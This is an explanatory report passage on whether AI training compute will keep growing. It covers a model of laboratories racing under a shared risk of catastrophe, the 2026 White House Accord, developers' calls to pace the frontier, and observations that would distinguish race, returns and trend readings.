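Over a longer period, growth would settle near the rate at which chips improve. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that training systems will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take 22 years, until about 2050. Commenters thought this too pessimistic. One pointed out that chip makers' profit margins would shrink in a slump, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. The author replied that this would happen only once and save less than three years. Another commenter calculated growth from chip production and chip efficiency instead of spending, and got 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17 but is still far below the recent trend.

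### If developers agree to slow down

An agreement among developers could slow the growth of training compute without a bust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such an agreement among three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to devote to capability research, which includes training stronger models. The model covers a "takeoff" period that starts when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

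A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. If one rule bound everyone, nobody would lose ground by waiting, and the reduction would only have to exceed the monthly cost of receiving profits later, r. A laboratory that decides alone requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. The first term is N times r because each laboratory counts only its own part of the danger it creates. The second term is what a laboratory would lose to its rivals by waiting. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a common rule requires a reduction of 0.25% a month, while a racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 8.3% a month.

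| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone, the others respond | 0.06% at one, 35% at two | – | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and chose κ to make the laboratories spend half their compute on research. The model therefore isn't evidence that real developers are racing. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but rivalry explains less of the difference.

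Gan also assumes that every laboratory's compute doubles every six months, whether or not there is an agreement. An agreement in his model therefore moves chips from research to customers and does not reduce the number developers buy. Cutting research from 50% of compute to 0.06% is more than an 800-fold reduction, and research compute would take almost five years to return to its old level at that growth rate. The rule with at most 12 months' delay would set it back about 16 months. A strict agreement could break the compute trend while spending on data centres continued as before.

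No such agreement exists. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page document as formalising self-regulation. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not limit speed or training compute. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits might still make development safer, but when he raises safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the laboratories also speed up and the chance of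 catastrophe falls only to 54%.

Rivals might slow down without a binding rule if they were frightened enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable one has moved ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, the leader eventually pauses to let safety catch up, and firms that are level with each other both hold back. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build up a lead before the other notices. Most AI developers keep their training compute secret, which is a serious obstacle to restraint.

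The heads of several AI developers have recently said they want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI support the call. Fudenberg and Koh add Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 1,300 computer scientists, who asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Putting the agreement into practice is harder, according to the full headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

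Anthropic has since taken a small step alone. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary measures. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself among the proposed principles and says OpenAI also wants to pace development.

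At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises about 20% in six weeks, so the delay would not show on a chart of the trend. It matters more as evidence of motive, because Anthropic's prospectus said the company would not slow frontier development on its own. Basu reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion in new funding on the day of the accord, even as Altman said he would postpone its stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

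### Observations that would tell the readings apart

| What happens | Law reading | Race reading | Returns reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer cuts its training budget for reasons of its own | Another soon sets the record, and the trend continues | Rivals that were matching it cut their budgets too | Rivals keep their budgets, or raise them to serve its customers |
| Revenue stalls while rivals are still training larger models | Growth continues | Developers keep spending for as long as they can borrow | Budgets stop growing within a year or two |
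| Finance becomes scarce | A temporary dip, then a return to the old line | A sudden fall at all the leading developers | A fall mainly at those whose customers don't cover their costs |
| All but one of the leading developers fall far behind | No lasting change | The leader's training runs stop growing | They keep growing if customers pay for better models |
| Developers agree to limit training and can check on one another | No prediction until the agreement takes effect | Training compute falls quickly, and most developers are relieved | Developers with profitable uses for larger runs press for exceptions |
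| The leaders run out of other users' chips | Growth falls to the rate of world chip supply | Developers bid up chip prices and give their largest runs a bigger share | Developers pay for more factories only if revenue justifies it |

A stall in revenue would be the best test between the race and returns readings, because they predict opposite responses to it and companies publish their revenue. The stall would have to last, because developers contract for chips years ahead and would keep receiving them for some time under either reading.

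Rivals' reaction to one developer's cut may not show which reading is right. In Gan's model with N laboratories, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would have without the prize, and by speeding up if it is less. The threshold is three times with three laboratories and eight times with four. Rivals that speed up might therefore still be racing. A slowdown by rivals is better evidence for the race reading, provided nothing else has reduced demand.

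Anthropic's postponed training run is a small test of this kind. If OpenAI, Google and xAI start their next runs on schedule, they were not simply matching Anthropic's pace. If they also wait, the reason could be less pressure from Anthropic or their own stated wish to slow down. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which unless the companies publish when their runs began and how much compute they used.
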